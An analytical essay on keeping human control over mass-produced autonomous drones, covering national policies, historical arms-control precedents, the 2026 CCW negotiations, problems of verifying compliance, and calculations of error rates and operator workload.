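Britain has a small army and plans to make it deadlier by relying more on uncrewed weapons. Its 2025 defence review proposed an army mix of 20 per cent crewed platforms, 40 per cent reusable uncrewed ones and 40 per cent "consumables", such as shells, missiles and one-way drones. Its rules allow this shift. According to The Cove, British policy from November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", and a related document commits Britain to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners also use the phrase meaningful human control, but Britain's wording lets the human role vary from one situation to another.

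Allies may also adopt looser American practices without changing their own rules. The Cove describes an imaginary Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner's AI model. The commander has to ask over the radio whether Australia's or the partner's standard applies. The Cove argues that, in practice, Australian officers work to whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool.

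Israel has used autonomous weapons for decades. Its Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, can find and attack enemy radars by itself. The more recent controversy is about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. In 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that the military relied heavily on Lavender's lists and that people checked them very briefly. The Israeli military said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it helped human analysts without replacing them, and that the published figures were baseless.

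People decided whether to attack, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. The dispute is about how meaningful those decisions were. Reports describe a list of 37,000 people and checks of about 20 seconds each. Checking the whole list would take about 206 hours at that rate. At two minutes each, it would take about 1,233 hours, which ten officers could finish in just over 15 eight-hour shifts each. Two minutes is still very little time to decide whether someone is a militant. But if the figures are right, a lack of staff does not explain the 20-second checks, and commanders could have required longer ones.

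China could build far more of almost every weapon than Taiwan could. Taiwan's defence planners have long promoted using large numbers of small, mobile weapons to stop an invasion. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US Indo-Pacific Command, said he wanted to be able to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay a Chinese fleet. Both ideas leave open who would approve each strike.

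People could check targets more easily at sea than over a town, because ships are large and slow and an invasion fleet might contain only hundreds of them. Ten operators who spent two minutes on each ship could check 200 in 40 minutes. If jamming cut their video links, a commander could approve attacks on warships within a set area after most civilian traffic had left. But China has practised carrying troops on civilian ferries. Drones programmed to attack only warships would let those ferries through, and drones programmed to attack any large ship could sink a ferry full of ordinary passengers.

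## Can international limits hold between unequal producers?

A limit on weapons is hardest to maintain when obeying it disadvantages one side much more than the other. A country with few drones might welcome a treaty that required a person to approve every strike, while a country with more drones than its operators can handle would have to leave some idle. Governments have faced similar choices over submarines, gas and landmines, and their record shows which limits they tend to break.

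### The submarine rules of 1930 and 1936

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when they attacked merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and with land or another ship close by. A protocol of 1936 restated the rule, and Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States accepted it.

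A submarine that obeyed the rule and surfaced to stop a ship gave up the surprise that made it useful, exposed its thin hull to gunfire and had no room for the people it was supposed to protect. The rule suited Britain, which had a huge surface fleet and depended on imports, far better than Germany, which began the Second World War with 57 submarines. Britain also armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made stopping the ships more dangerous. Germany loosened its orders in stages and was soon sinking ships without warning.

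The United States could build far more ships than Japan, yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule against such warfare therefore failed to restrain either the weaker or the stronger producer. The weaker navy broke it because submarines were its best weapon, and the stronger one because sinking merchant ships was a fast way to cut off an island enemy's oil and food.

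After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. It declined to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but found that sinking neutral ships without warning in zones that Germany had declared violated the 1936 protocol. The judges said that a captain could not sink a ship if he could not rescue its crew. They sentenced Dönitz to ten years in prison but did not base the sentence on his breaches of submarine law. They excluded those breaches because of a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the American admiral Chester Nimitz's testimony that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific.

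The judges thus upheld the rule but imposed no penalty for breaking it, because the winners had broken it too. A treaty that required approval for each strike could end the same way. Like the submarine rule, it would add a step for each target, and that step would hinder forces most when the enemy was jamming radios or attacking in large numbers. A rule that made a commander answer for each mission would be easier to keep, because it would not slow the attack.

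### Why Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty

The 1997 landmine treaty bans mines that a person sets off by stepping on or approaching them. Russia never joined. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed more freedom in how they defended themselves. Finland announced its plan to leave in April. President Alexander Stubb said Finland's neighbour was an aggressive state outside the treaty that used mines ruthlessly. All five countries gave notice that summer, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect in February 2026.

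In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. The government argued that Russia used these weapons, that they worked well against large attacking forces, and that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would not use. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined the convention.

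Mines and cluster munitions are cheap ways for a small army to slow a large one. These governments objected to giving up such weapons when the country they feared had not. They did not claim that either weapon had become less dangerous to civilians. Some mainly wanted to keep the option of using them later. Estonia's defence minister, for example, said his country had no current plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines.

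Norway borders Russia and stayed in the landmine treaty, so the border did not make withdrawal inevitable. About 160 other countries also stayed. The treaty also makes it hard to leave during a war, when countries are most tempted to. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, and a country at war remains a member until the war ends. Ukraine, unable to leave, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension.

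### Limits that lasted

A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. It came early enough to stop armies from depending on them, although the Pentagon had been developing portable lasers that could damage eyes and a Chinese company had offered one for sale. More than a hundred states have joined the protocol, including China, Russia and the United States, and blinding lasers have not become a regular weapon of war.

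The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons required armies to give up little. They can still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and damage sensors, and the ban does not cover blindness that those lasers cause by accident. Soldiers can stop an enemy with a rifle instead of a blinding laser, but submarines that obeyed the 1936 protocol on submarine warfare had no equally good way to attack a convoy.

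Gas is a harder case because it had real military uses. A 1925 protocol banned its use in war, and the main powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War largely kept it off the battlefield despite holding large stocks. Each side expected the other to retaliate. Italy, by contrast, used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents that could not retaliate with gas.

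| Limit | What compliance cost | Had the feared rival accepted it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | surprise and the submarine's own safety | yes | both sides broke it |
| Gas, 1925 | a weapon with some uses | in part | held where the enemy could retaliate |
| Landmines, 1997 | a cheap defence against a larger army | no | five of Russia's neighbours left |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | a cheap defence against a larger army | no | Lithuania left |
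| Blinding lasers, 1995 | very little | yes | lasted |

The international weapons limits that lasted either required little sacrifice or applied between enemies who could punish a breach. A ban on drones that nobody can control or predict would require little sacrifice because few commanders want such a weapon, so it would probably last. Requiring human approval for each strike is a much greater sacrifice for a side with idle drones, and a country with a fifth as many drones can make only a weak threat to retaliate if that side breaks the rule.

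### The elements agreed in September 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the CCW, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years writing the "elements" of a possible agreement, and adopted them on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed what they cover:

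- a description of the weapons;
- prohibitions and restrictions that follow from the law of war;
- a requirement for human judgement and control;
- steps to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life;
- responsibility and accountability.

The description draws nearly the same line as the Pentagon's directive. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day that the description excludes systems sent against a particular group of targets that people have picked, but covers systems that choose their own targets within a class.

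Human control in this text can mean something less than approval of each strike. Türkiye, a major drone exporter, said for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control. It also understood one paragraph to allow autonomous functions within mission limits a person had authorised beforehand, which is close to mission-level approval. Its interpretation does not bind anyone else, but it shows how a producer could accept the elements without changing how it fights.

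The draft that the group discussed in August required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch found that the final text dropped these terms, along with references to design and development, according to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, a Cypriot report on a Washington Post investigation. The investigation found that the United States and Russia had pushed to weaken safeguards that many other states supported.

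In den Bosch also removed a paragraph on manufacturing. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia wanted the text to address the transfer of such weapons to others. The omission was important because the problem comes partly from mass production, although a duty not to manufacture unlawful weapons would not have capped the output of lawful ones.

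The ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations, but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Earlier drafts had contained the second limit. It would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, which is a military objective only because of its current use and may be carrying civilians again by the time the drone arrives.

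### The votes and the November conference

UN General Assembly resolutions can pass by majority, but they do not bind states. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that 152 countries voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 166 for the second in 2024, with three against. The second did not order negotiations because the United States and a few others vigorously opposed them. Anews reports that in October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution that the ICRC described as a call to negotiate an instrument. Support therefore hardly fell, even though the request was firmer.

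The CCW's conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In a working paper of 4 November, the United States had instead proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. Russia held up the opening session by demanding that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

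By Friday, delegates were considering a draft that asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*. Early on Saturday 21 November they agreed on a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some states had refused the word "negotiate".

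Some press accounts report an agreement to develop an international pact, while others report only an extension of the talks. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry statement that describes a mandate to begin drafting an instrument regulating the use of these weapons. Switzerland chaired the conference and had reason to present the result favourably, but its description fits the mandate's wording better than "more talks" does. The expert group may also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including making it a binding protocol, though any state can still block that recommendation in 2028.

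### What the main parties want

Russia opposes new restrictions. At the September meeting it repeated that states should choose their own methods of human control. It said that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing argument for preventive bans, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Yet it insisted that the CCW, where it has a veto, was the only suitable place to discuss them. According to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately filibustered in November while the Americans looked for a compromise.

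The United States also thinks existing law is enough. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that US delegates again declined to accept fixed thresholds for human control in March. The November paper argued that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create different rules for countries that ratify it and those that do not. Breaking Defense reported that Washington had a similar concern in 2023, when it feared that a treaty would hold back only the countries that complied.

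Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty because it bound them and not Russia, which supports this worry. But a non-binding instrument would not fix the problem, because it would bind neither side. A government could also abandon it immediately, whereas the landmine treaty requires six months' notice and bars states at war from leaving.

Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing binding rules. In 2025 all three even voted against a resolution to hold informal exchanges on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

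China was not among the five, nor among the five that abstained. In September it told the CCW that it supported the "continuous development of rules" and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. That position is more favorable to regulation than Russia's, but it commits China to very little while China defines unacceptable weapons so narrowly. China could probably build more small drones than any other country, but it risks little by supporting a process in which it has a veto.

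Reports differ on where France and Germany stand. The Guardian listed them among the powers that preferred a non-binding agreement, while the American broadcaster NPR counted them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Both countries appear in an official working paper from Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), submitted on behalf of 44 states that were ready to move to negotiations. The two news reports may both be partly right, because a state can be ready to negotiate and still prefer a non-binding result, or can change its mind within a year.

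Finland is on the same list, although it had given notice four months earlier that it would leave the landmine treaty. Poland and the Baltic states are not on it. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported or could accept a protocol in November. So countries facing a larger army don't automatically reject limits on autonomous weapons, perhaps because they expect to have a say in those limits or hope that Russia would have to accept them too.

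The states that want a treaty must decide whether to keep seeking everyone's consent. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had backed negotiations on binding rules by September 2026. Austria said another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the remaining disputes. Campaigners want states to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes the choice as one between a strong instrument and consensus.

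A treaty written elsewhere could include the ICRC's bans, and although the largest producers would probably stay out, it might still influence them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but it stopped deploying anti-personnel mines for many years and reduced its stocks. The treaty's influence had limits, because in 2024 the United States supplied these mines to Ukraine when Russian infantry was advancing.

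### One drone, two ways to use it

Even if China, Russia and the United States all signed a treaty, each would need to know whether the others were obeying it. Nuclear inspectors can often measure what a treaty bans. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They point out that nothing comparable exists for AI systems, and that methods for examining how a neural network works are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept.

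Compliance would also be hard to verify in drones. Equipment such as Ukraine's ZIR kit can wait for a pilot's approval or choose targets itself, so a treaty could permit one drone and ban another with the same frame, camera and computer. A technician could turn a permitted drone into a banned one by loading a file, then change it back before an inspector arrived.

The September text is meant to stop governments from using a weapon's stated purpose to avoid the rules. According to In den Bosch, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and it does not matter what a system was designed to do or mainly does. An army could not exempt a drone by promising that pilots would always choose the targets.

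This wording creates a different problem, because negotiators will have to choose between a definition of "capable" that covers too much and one that is easy to evade. If a drone counts as capable whenever it has a suitable camera and computer, the definition could cover many drones with terminal guidance, including those that attack only what a pilot has selected. If the drone must also have the targeting software on board, an army can remove it from the category in minutes by deleting that software.

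The sheer number of drones is less of an obstacle to inspection than it may seem. Suppose a country has 100,000 drones and has secretly loaded banned software onto 5 per cent of them. The chance that a random sample of n drones contains at least one is:

**chance of detection = 1 − 0.95ⁿ**

Inspecting a sample of 60 drones gives about a 95 per cent chance of detection, and the chance would be nearly the same if the country had a million drones. But this only works if the inspectors choose the sample, can read the code and arrive before anyone changes it. The country could also change the software after the inspection, so a clean result applies only to the day the drones were checked.

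Battlefield evidence can help show whether an attack broke the limits. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia reported finding an unencrypted module whose code listed the objects the drone would attack. But an army that wanted to hide a breach could encrypt the software or make the drone erase it just before impact. Witnesses on the ground can't tell whether a pilot or a program steered a drone into a truck.

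### Which remedies would constrain a mass producer?

Records of each approval would do most to expose a mass producer that kept people in the loop in name only. The operator's station could store the time, image and decision for every strike, so the record would survive the loss of the drone. Anyone reading the log could see how little time each check took, and sealing each entry with a code would make later changes easier to detect. But the state would hold the logs and would be unlikely to show them to an enemy during a war, because they would reveal its crews' locations and methods. If one approval covered a whole mission, a single entry could cover a thousand drones. The log would then show who was responsible but would barely slow the side with more drones.

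Inspecting code is less promising. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the elements should require states to share source code or training data, and other exporters have the same commercial and military reasons to refuse. Letting inspectors see the code would also show the owner's enemies how to fool the weapon.

Physical restrictions would be harder to undo than software ones. A treaty could require a circuit that arms the warhead only after it receives a code from an operator. A pilot could send the code on locking on to a target, before jamming cut the link, so the rule would still allow terminal guidance. Inspectors could open a sample of drones and check the wiring without reading the targeting software. If removing the circuit took ten minutes, a force with 100,000 drones would need about 16,700 hours of work, or three weeks for 100 technicians working eight hours a day, while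 a software update might take one night. The delay grows with the number of drones, so it would affect a mass producer more than its rival, although a mass producer could assign more technicians. The circuit would not prove that the operator had looked carefully before sending the code, and a new factory could leave it out from the start.

A limit on numbers would address unequal production most directly, and states have agreed to such limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the parties could count them. But Japan resented its lower limit and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

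Small drones are much harder to count than battleships. If a treaty capped each side at 100,000 FPV drones, a country with Ukraine's claimed capacity of eight million a year could build that many again in less than five days. Inspectors would have to watch hundreds of workshops and the civilian factories that supply them. Shahed-type drones would be easier to limit because they are large and need engines and warheads, but a basic Shahed flies to coordinates that people chose and may not be autonomous. An equal cap would also take away the larger producer's main advantage, so that producer would probably demand a higher limit for itself or refuse to sign.

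The ICRC's ban on targeting people would matter a great deal in a war like Ukraine's, where small drones hunt soldiers as well as vehicles. A mass producer that obeyed it could not release thousands of drones to search for infantry without a person choosing each target or group. Captured software might reveal a breach if it contained a target category for people. But a drone that attacks a truck kills the people inside, so an army could do much of the same harm with drones programmed to target only vehicles.

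The ban would also repeat the problem of the landmine treaty. The ICRC's proposed text covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same words the landmine treaty uses to define a mine. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have just regained the right to use such weapons against a larger army. They would have little reason to give it up again for airborne weapons unless Russia did the same.

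A rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would have prohibited the Zaporizhzhia strike, if the software did choose a propane tank as its target. Outsiders could partly check compliance by looking at what a country's drones hit, without seeing any code. But a defender may need to attack civilian transport that an invader has borrowed, such as the ferries China might use against Taiwan. A ferry full of troops would be a military objective by use rather than by nature, so Taiwan could attack it under this rule only if a person chose that ship or group of ships. Making that choice would become very difficult once jamming cut the video links.

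## Which forms of human control still work with thousands of weapons?

People can control a weapon without choosing each of its targets. They can test its software before use, decide where and when to release it, set a time limit, or keep the ability to recall it. Some of these controls take about as much work for ten thousand drones as for ten, while others take more with each added drone. Several stop working when jamming cuts the radio link.

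### How the cost of control grows with numbers

An army might send out 1,000 drones in ten missions of 100 each, with every drone finding three possible targets. If an operator takes 20 seconds over each target, per-strike approval takes about 17 hours of operators' time. With 10,000 drones in ten missions of 1,000, it takes about 167 hours. Mission-level approval takes 20 hours in both cases if a commander and staff need two hours to plan each mission.

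Letting operators veto strikes, rather than requiring them to approve each one, saves time only if some attacks go ahead unexamined. Operators who examine every target before the drone strikes need the same 17 or 167 hours under either system.

The 20 hours for mission-level approval also depend on where the extra drones go. If 1,000 drones search the same valley that 100 would have searched, the commander studies the same roads, villages and friendly positions. If they spread over ten valleys, the commander has to study all ten. The work grows more with the amount of ground and the variety of targets than with the number of drones.

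The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group GGE on LAWS, lists limits that a commander can set in advance: the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep such limits in the final text. Setting these limits takes the same time for one drone as for a thousand, although each drone needs a clock and a way to determine its position. A one-way drone can attack only once, so the limit on engagements is the number of drones that the commander releases, and mass production pushes that number up.

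| Form of control | What the cost grows with | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Per-strike approval | possible targets | the drone holds fire, unless a person has already chosen its target |
| Supervision with a veto | possible targets, if operators examine each one | the drone attacks and nobody can stop it |
| Mission-level approval | missions, and the ground they cover | no effect |
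| Limits of place, time and target type | missions, plus a small cost per weapon | the limits hold while the clock, navigation and software work |
| Recall | weapons, since each needs a link | recall fails |
| Self-deactivation | weapons, at a small cost each | it still works |
| Testing before release | software versions | no effect |

### When the link fails

A lost communications link has the same effect as a distracted operator. A drone that needs approval holds its fire, but one that attacks unless vetoed goes ahead, and the operator may not even know that it had found a target.

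Engineers could reverse this by letting the drone attack only while it keeps receiving a signal confirming that it still has permission. But an enemy with a strong jammer could stop a whole swarm from attacking, and a commander who expected jamming would be tempted to switch the feature off.

A programmed response to a lost link is more practical. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on whether certification could replace control during use, gives the example of the US Air Force's Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses contact with its operators. A cheap one-way drone has nowhere to land, but it can disarm its warhead and crash. Under the draft from the GGE on LAWS, people should be able to deactivate weapons in time "and/or" the weapons should be able to destroy or disable themselves. Because of the "or", a timer that disables the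 drone would be enough, even if nobody could reach it in flight.

Timers sometimes fail too. If an army releases 10,000 drones, 3,000 of them find no target, and one timer in a hundred doesn't work, thirty live warheads are left in fields. That number grows in proportion to the number of drones.

Limits on where a weapon may operate depend on its navigation. False satellite signals can mislead a drone about its position, so that it leaves the permitted area while its software still places it inside. Comparing the camera's view with stored images of the terrain gives some protection. A time limit is the hardest limit for an enemy to defeat because it needs only a clock.

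### Does mass production make testing cheaper?

One test programme can cover every drone with the same software, so a large producer pays less per drone for testing. Frequent updates take away much of that saving. The table uses invented prices of $5 million for a full test programme and $500,000 for a partial test after a small update, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| Drones built in a year | One version | Six versions, each fully tested | Six versions, one full test and five partial |
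|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $500 per drone | $3,000 per drone | $750 per drone |
| 100,000 | $50 per drone | $300 per drone | $75 per drone |

Six versions a year is realistic, since Bronk and Watling found that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks. Fully testing each version would cost the smaller producer as much per drone as the Pentagon hopes to pay for the whole weapon. Testing therefore burdens the smaller producer more, unlike per-strike approval, which restricts the larger one more.

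Testing also takes time. If a version stays useful for eight weeks and testing takes four, soldiers can use it for only four. An army under attack will want to skip the tests, especially if the old version no longer works against the enemy's latest jammers.

Partial tests save money only if engineers can tell which updates matter. The draft from the GGE on LAWS calls for a legal review of changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A new radio frequency would probably not qualify, while a retrained image classifier would. The Pentagon's directive is broader because, as Human Rights Watch notes, it requires a new review when the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those officials considered before. In Ukraine that could happen every few weeks. According to The Cove, scholars have not settled whether software that only recommends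 targets needs another legal review each time its model is updated, retrained or replaced. It should, at least when the update changes which objects the model recommends, because the earlier review no longer describes the tool officers are using.

The amount of testing also depends on how many mistakes are tolerable. If software wrongly accepts a fraction p of the objects that aren't lawful targets, its chance of getting through a test on n such objects without a mistake is:

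**chance of a clean test = (1 − p)ⁿ**

If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in a test on 3,000 objects is about 5 per cent. A test on 3,000 objects with no errors is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided that the objects resemble what the drones will meet. A test would need about 30,000 objects to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

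Mass production reduces the test burden per drone only if the army accepts that harm will rise with the size of its force. An army that releases ten times as many drones, and wants no more wrongful attacks than before, needs an error rate ten times lower. Proving that rate takes about ten times as many test objects, so the test burden per drone stays the same.

Tests on single drones can miss other problems. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of emergent behaviour, meaning that parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody programmed. For example, two hundred drones that share information might all accept one drone's mistake. Testers would have to fly the drones together to see whether this happens.

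### Two hundred drones and ten wrongful attacks

A commander releases 200 drones to hunt military vehicles. Each drone meets 50 objects that are not lawful targets, such as tractors, buses and delivery vans, and its classifier wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of them. The expected number of wrongful attacks is:

**drones × objects each one meets × error rate = 200 × 50 × 1/1,000 = 10**

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds excellent, yet it leads to about ten attacks on civilian vehicles because the drones make 10,000 judgements between them. (The exact figure for one-way drones is 9.8, since a drone that has attacked one object can't attack another. It would be lower still if many drones found real targets first.)

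| Change to the mission | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| An area a fifth of the size, so each drone meets 10 such objects | 2 |
| A narrower target type that cuts the error rate to 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| A second check that catches nine mistakes in ten | 1 |
| All three changes together | 0.04, or one in 25 missions |
| Ten times as many drones, with no other change | 100 |

Shrinking the area helps only if the commander also shortens the mission. A drone that circles over ten vehicles for an hour may examine each one five times, which brings it back to 50 judgements. If its mistakes are random, each judgement is a new chance to make one.

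Limiting the weapons to a narrower type of target works because some military vehicles look less like civilian vehicles than others do. Few buses resemble a tank with a long gun, but many resemble an army truck. The tradeoff is that an army that limits its weapons to such tanks can't use them against enemy trucks.

A person can do the second check, and needs to look only at objects that the classifier has accepted. With 200 one-way drones, that means a little over 200 requests, or about 70 minutes of work at 20 seconds each, compared with 56 hours for all 10,000 objects. Ten operators could finish the requests in seven minutes if they arrived evenly. Operators can do this check only while the drones have a video link.

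The second check also works less well if it repeats the mistakes of the first. An operator who sees the same blurred picture as the classifier, with a box already drawn around the "tank", may catch three of ten mistakes instead of nine, which would leave seven wrongful attacks. A thermal camera or a soldier watching the road gives better protection because either one adds information the classifier didn't have.

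These averages don't show how errors cluster. All 200 drones run the same software, so if it mistakes one model of farm trailer for a rocket launcher, it will do so wherever that trailer appears. Many missions might then cause no wrongful attacks, while one in a farming district might cause dozens. A short trial outside such a district would not have revealed the danger.

A constant error rate also does more harm at larger scale because more drones may examine the same object. If 200 drones each examine the same tractor once, and their errors are random, the chance that at least one attacks it is 18 per cent. If 2,000 drones do so, the chance is 86 per cent, and the tractor's driver would probably not survive.

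Releasing ten times as many drones destroys ten times as many lawful targets, which keeps the harm in proportion, but only until the targets run out. If the valley holds 150 military vehicles, the first few hundred drones may destroy nearly all of them, and the rest will search among tractors and vans. Releasing the drones in waves and counting the remaining targets after each wave would avoid much of this waste and harm.

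### Can one commander judge a mass release?

The law of war judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, and does not require certainty about each target. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from ICRAC, a group of scholars concerned with robot weapons, reports the view that commanders still judge proportionality because they decide when to use autonomous weapons and which kinds to use. For a mass release, that judgement would rest on a calculation like the one above. The commander needs to know roughly how many civilian objects the drones will meet, how often the software makes mistakes in such surroundings, and how much military advantage the attack would bring.

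If any of these is missing, the commander is guessing, even if they are accountable for releasing the weapons. An officer may know the error rate from tests in open country but not the rate in a town after an air raid, where smoke covers the streets and people load furniture onto trucks.

Even with good figures, it is unclear whether the commander should judge the release as one attack or as 200. If it is one attack, the commander weighs ten struck civilian vehicles against perhaps 150 destroyed military ones, but if it is 200, ten of the attacks have no military value. When Britain and several other states ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they declared that military advantage means the advantage from an attack as a whole, which favours judging the release as one attack. But the same protocol forbids an attacker to bombard several clearly separate military objectives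 in a town as if they were one. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. On either reading, a commander has a much better case for making a single judgement when the targets are an armoured column in a valley than when they are vehicles scattered across a city.

Proportionality usually concerns harm to people near a target, but here the drones would aim at the ten civilian vehicles themselves, because their software had mistaken them for targets. A commander could argue that a rare, honest mistake doesn't violate distinction, since soldiers make such mistakes too. That argument is weaker when the commander expected ten such mistakes and could have prevented most of them by choosing a smaller area.

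People set only one limit, the area to be attacked, on the autonomous drones that a Ukrainian company says it released near Bakhmut. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes the manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying of that area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Such a release is lawful only if everyone in the area is a combatant who is still fighting and stays that way until the drones arrive. That may be a fair assumption for ten minutes on an empty stretch of front line, but few places would justify it for a day.

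### Is responsibility at launch enough?

Horowitz thinks a person meets the requirement for human control if they understand the weapon, activate it in a context they believe is lawful and remain accountable. He told Schneider that pilots have worked this way since the 1980s with missiles that home in on radar. The pilot fires in the belief that a legitimate radar is there, and after that nobody supervises the missile or can recall it, even if the radar turns out to be on a hospital roof. Drones that search for tanks add an image classifier, but he thinks the human's duty is the same.

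The anti-radar missile is a good precedent for releasing a weapon that nobody can call back, but a weaker one for releasing many at once. The pilot usually has reason to think a particular radar is in a particular place and fires one missile at it, while someone who sends 200 drones into a district may have no particular vehicle in mind.

The ICRC (2026) similarly objects that users will probably not know what an autonomous weapon will strike. Horowitz could reply that a gun crew firing at a map square doesn't know exactly whom the shell will hit either. The best answer to him is that a shell lands within a minute or so, before much can change, whereas a drone may hunt for hours. The commander's knowledge gets steadily worse during that time, so a short time limit addresses the ICRC's concern better than approval at launch.

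The two sides disagree less than they seem to about weapons that attack equipment. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It objects that armed forces are loosening these constraints while swarms and AI make the weapons harder to limit. A commander who used such weapons only against tanks, in open country and on short missions would meet most of both sides' demands.

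They remain far apart on weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because soldiers can be wounded or surrender. Nobody can know at launch whether a soldier will surrender forty minutes later. The best reply is that human operators also make mistakes about whom they may attack. In Reed's *What Comes After Geneva?*, a soldier recalls arguments at a drone school near Kyiv over attacks on medical evacuations, and how hard it is to tell a medic from an armed soldier with a stretcher through a narrow video feed. Some students treated the uncertainty as permission to attack. But an operator who recognises a surrender can at least choose to spare the person. Software would need a reliable way to recognise surrender to do the same, and until tests show that it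 has one, the ICRC's argument is stronger.

Human Rights Watch, which criticised the Pentagon's standard as unclear, also found that the 2023 directive narrowed what counts as a failure. An "unintended engagement" used to include damage to people or objects that operators didn't mean to target, but now covers only force used against them. A drone that hits the right tank and kills a family in the house beside it might therefore count as a success. A Pentagon official said the change was meant to broaden the term. Whatever its purpose, testers who count only strikes on the wrong targets will understate the harm a commander needs to estimate.

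The Pentagon has a good reason to want a flexible standard, since a limit of ten drones per operator might be reckless over a market and needlessly strict at sea. But it could keep the flexible standard and still publish the limits it sets for each type of weapon, or at least show them to Congress.

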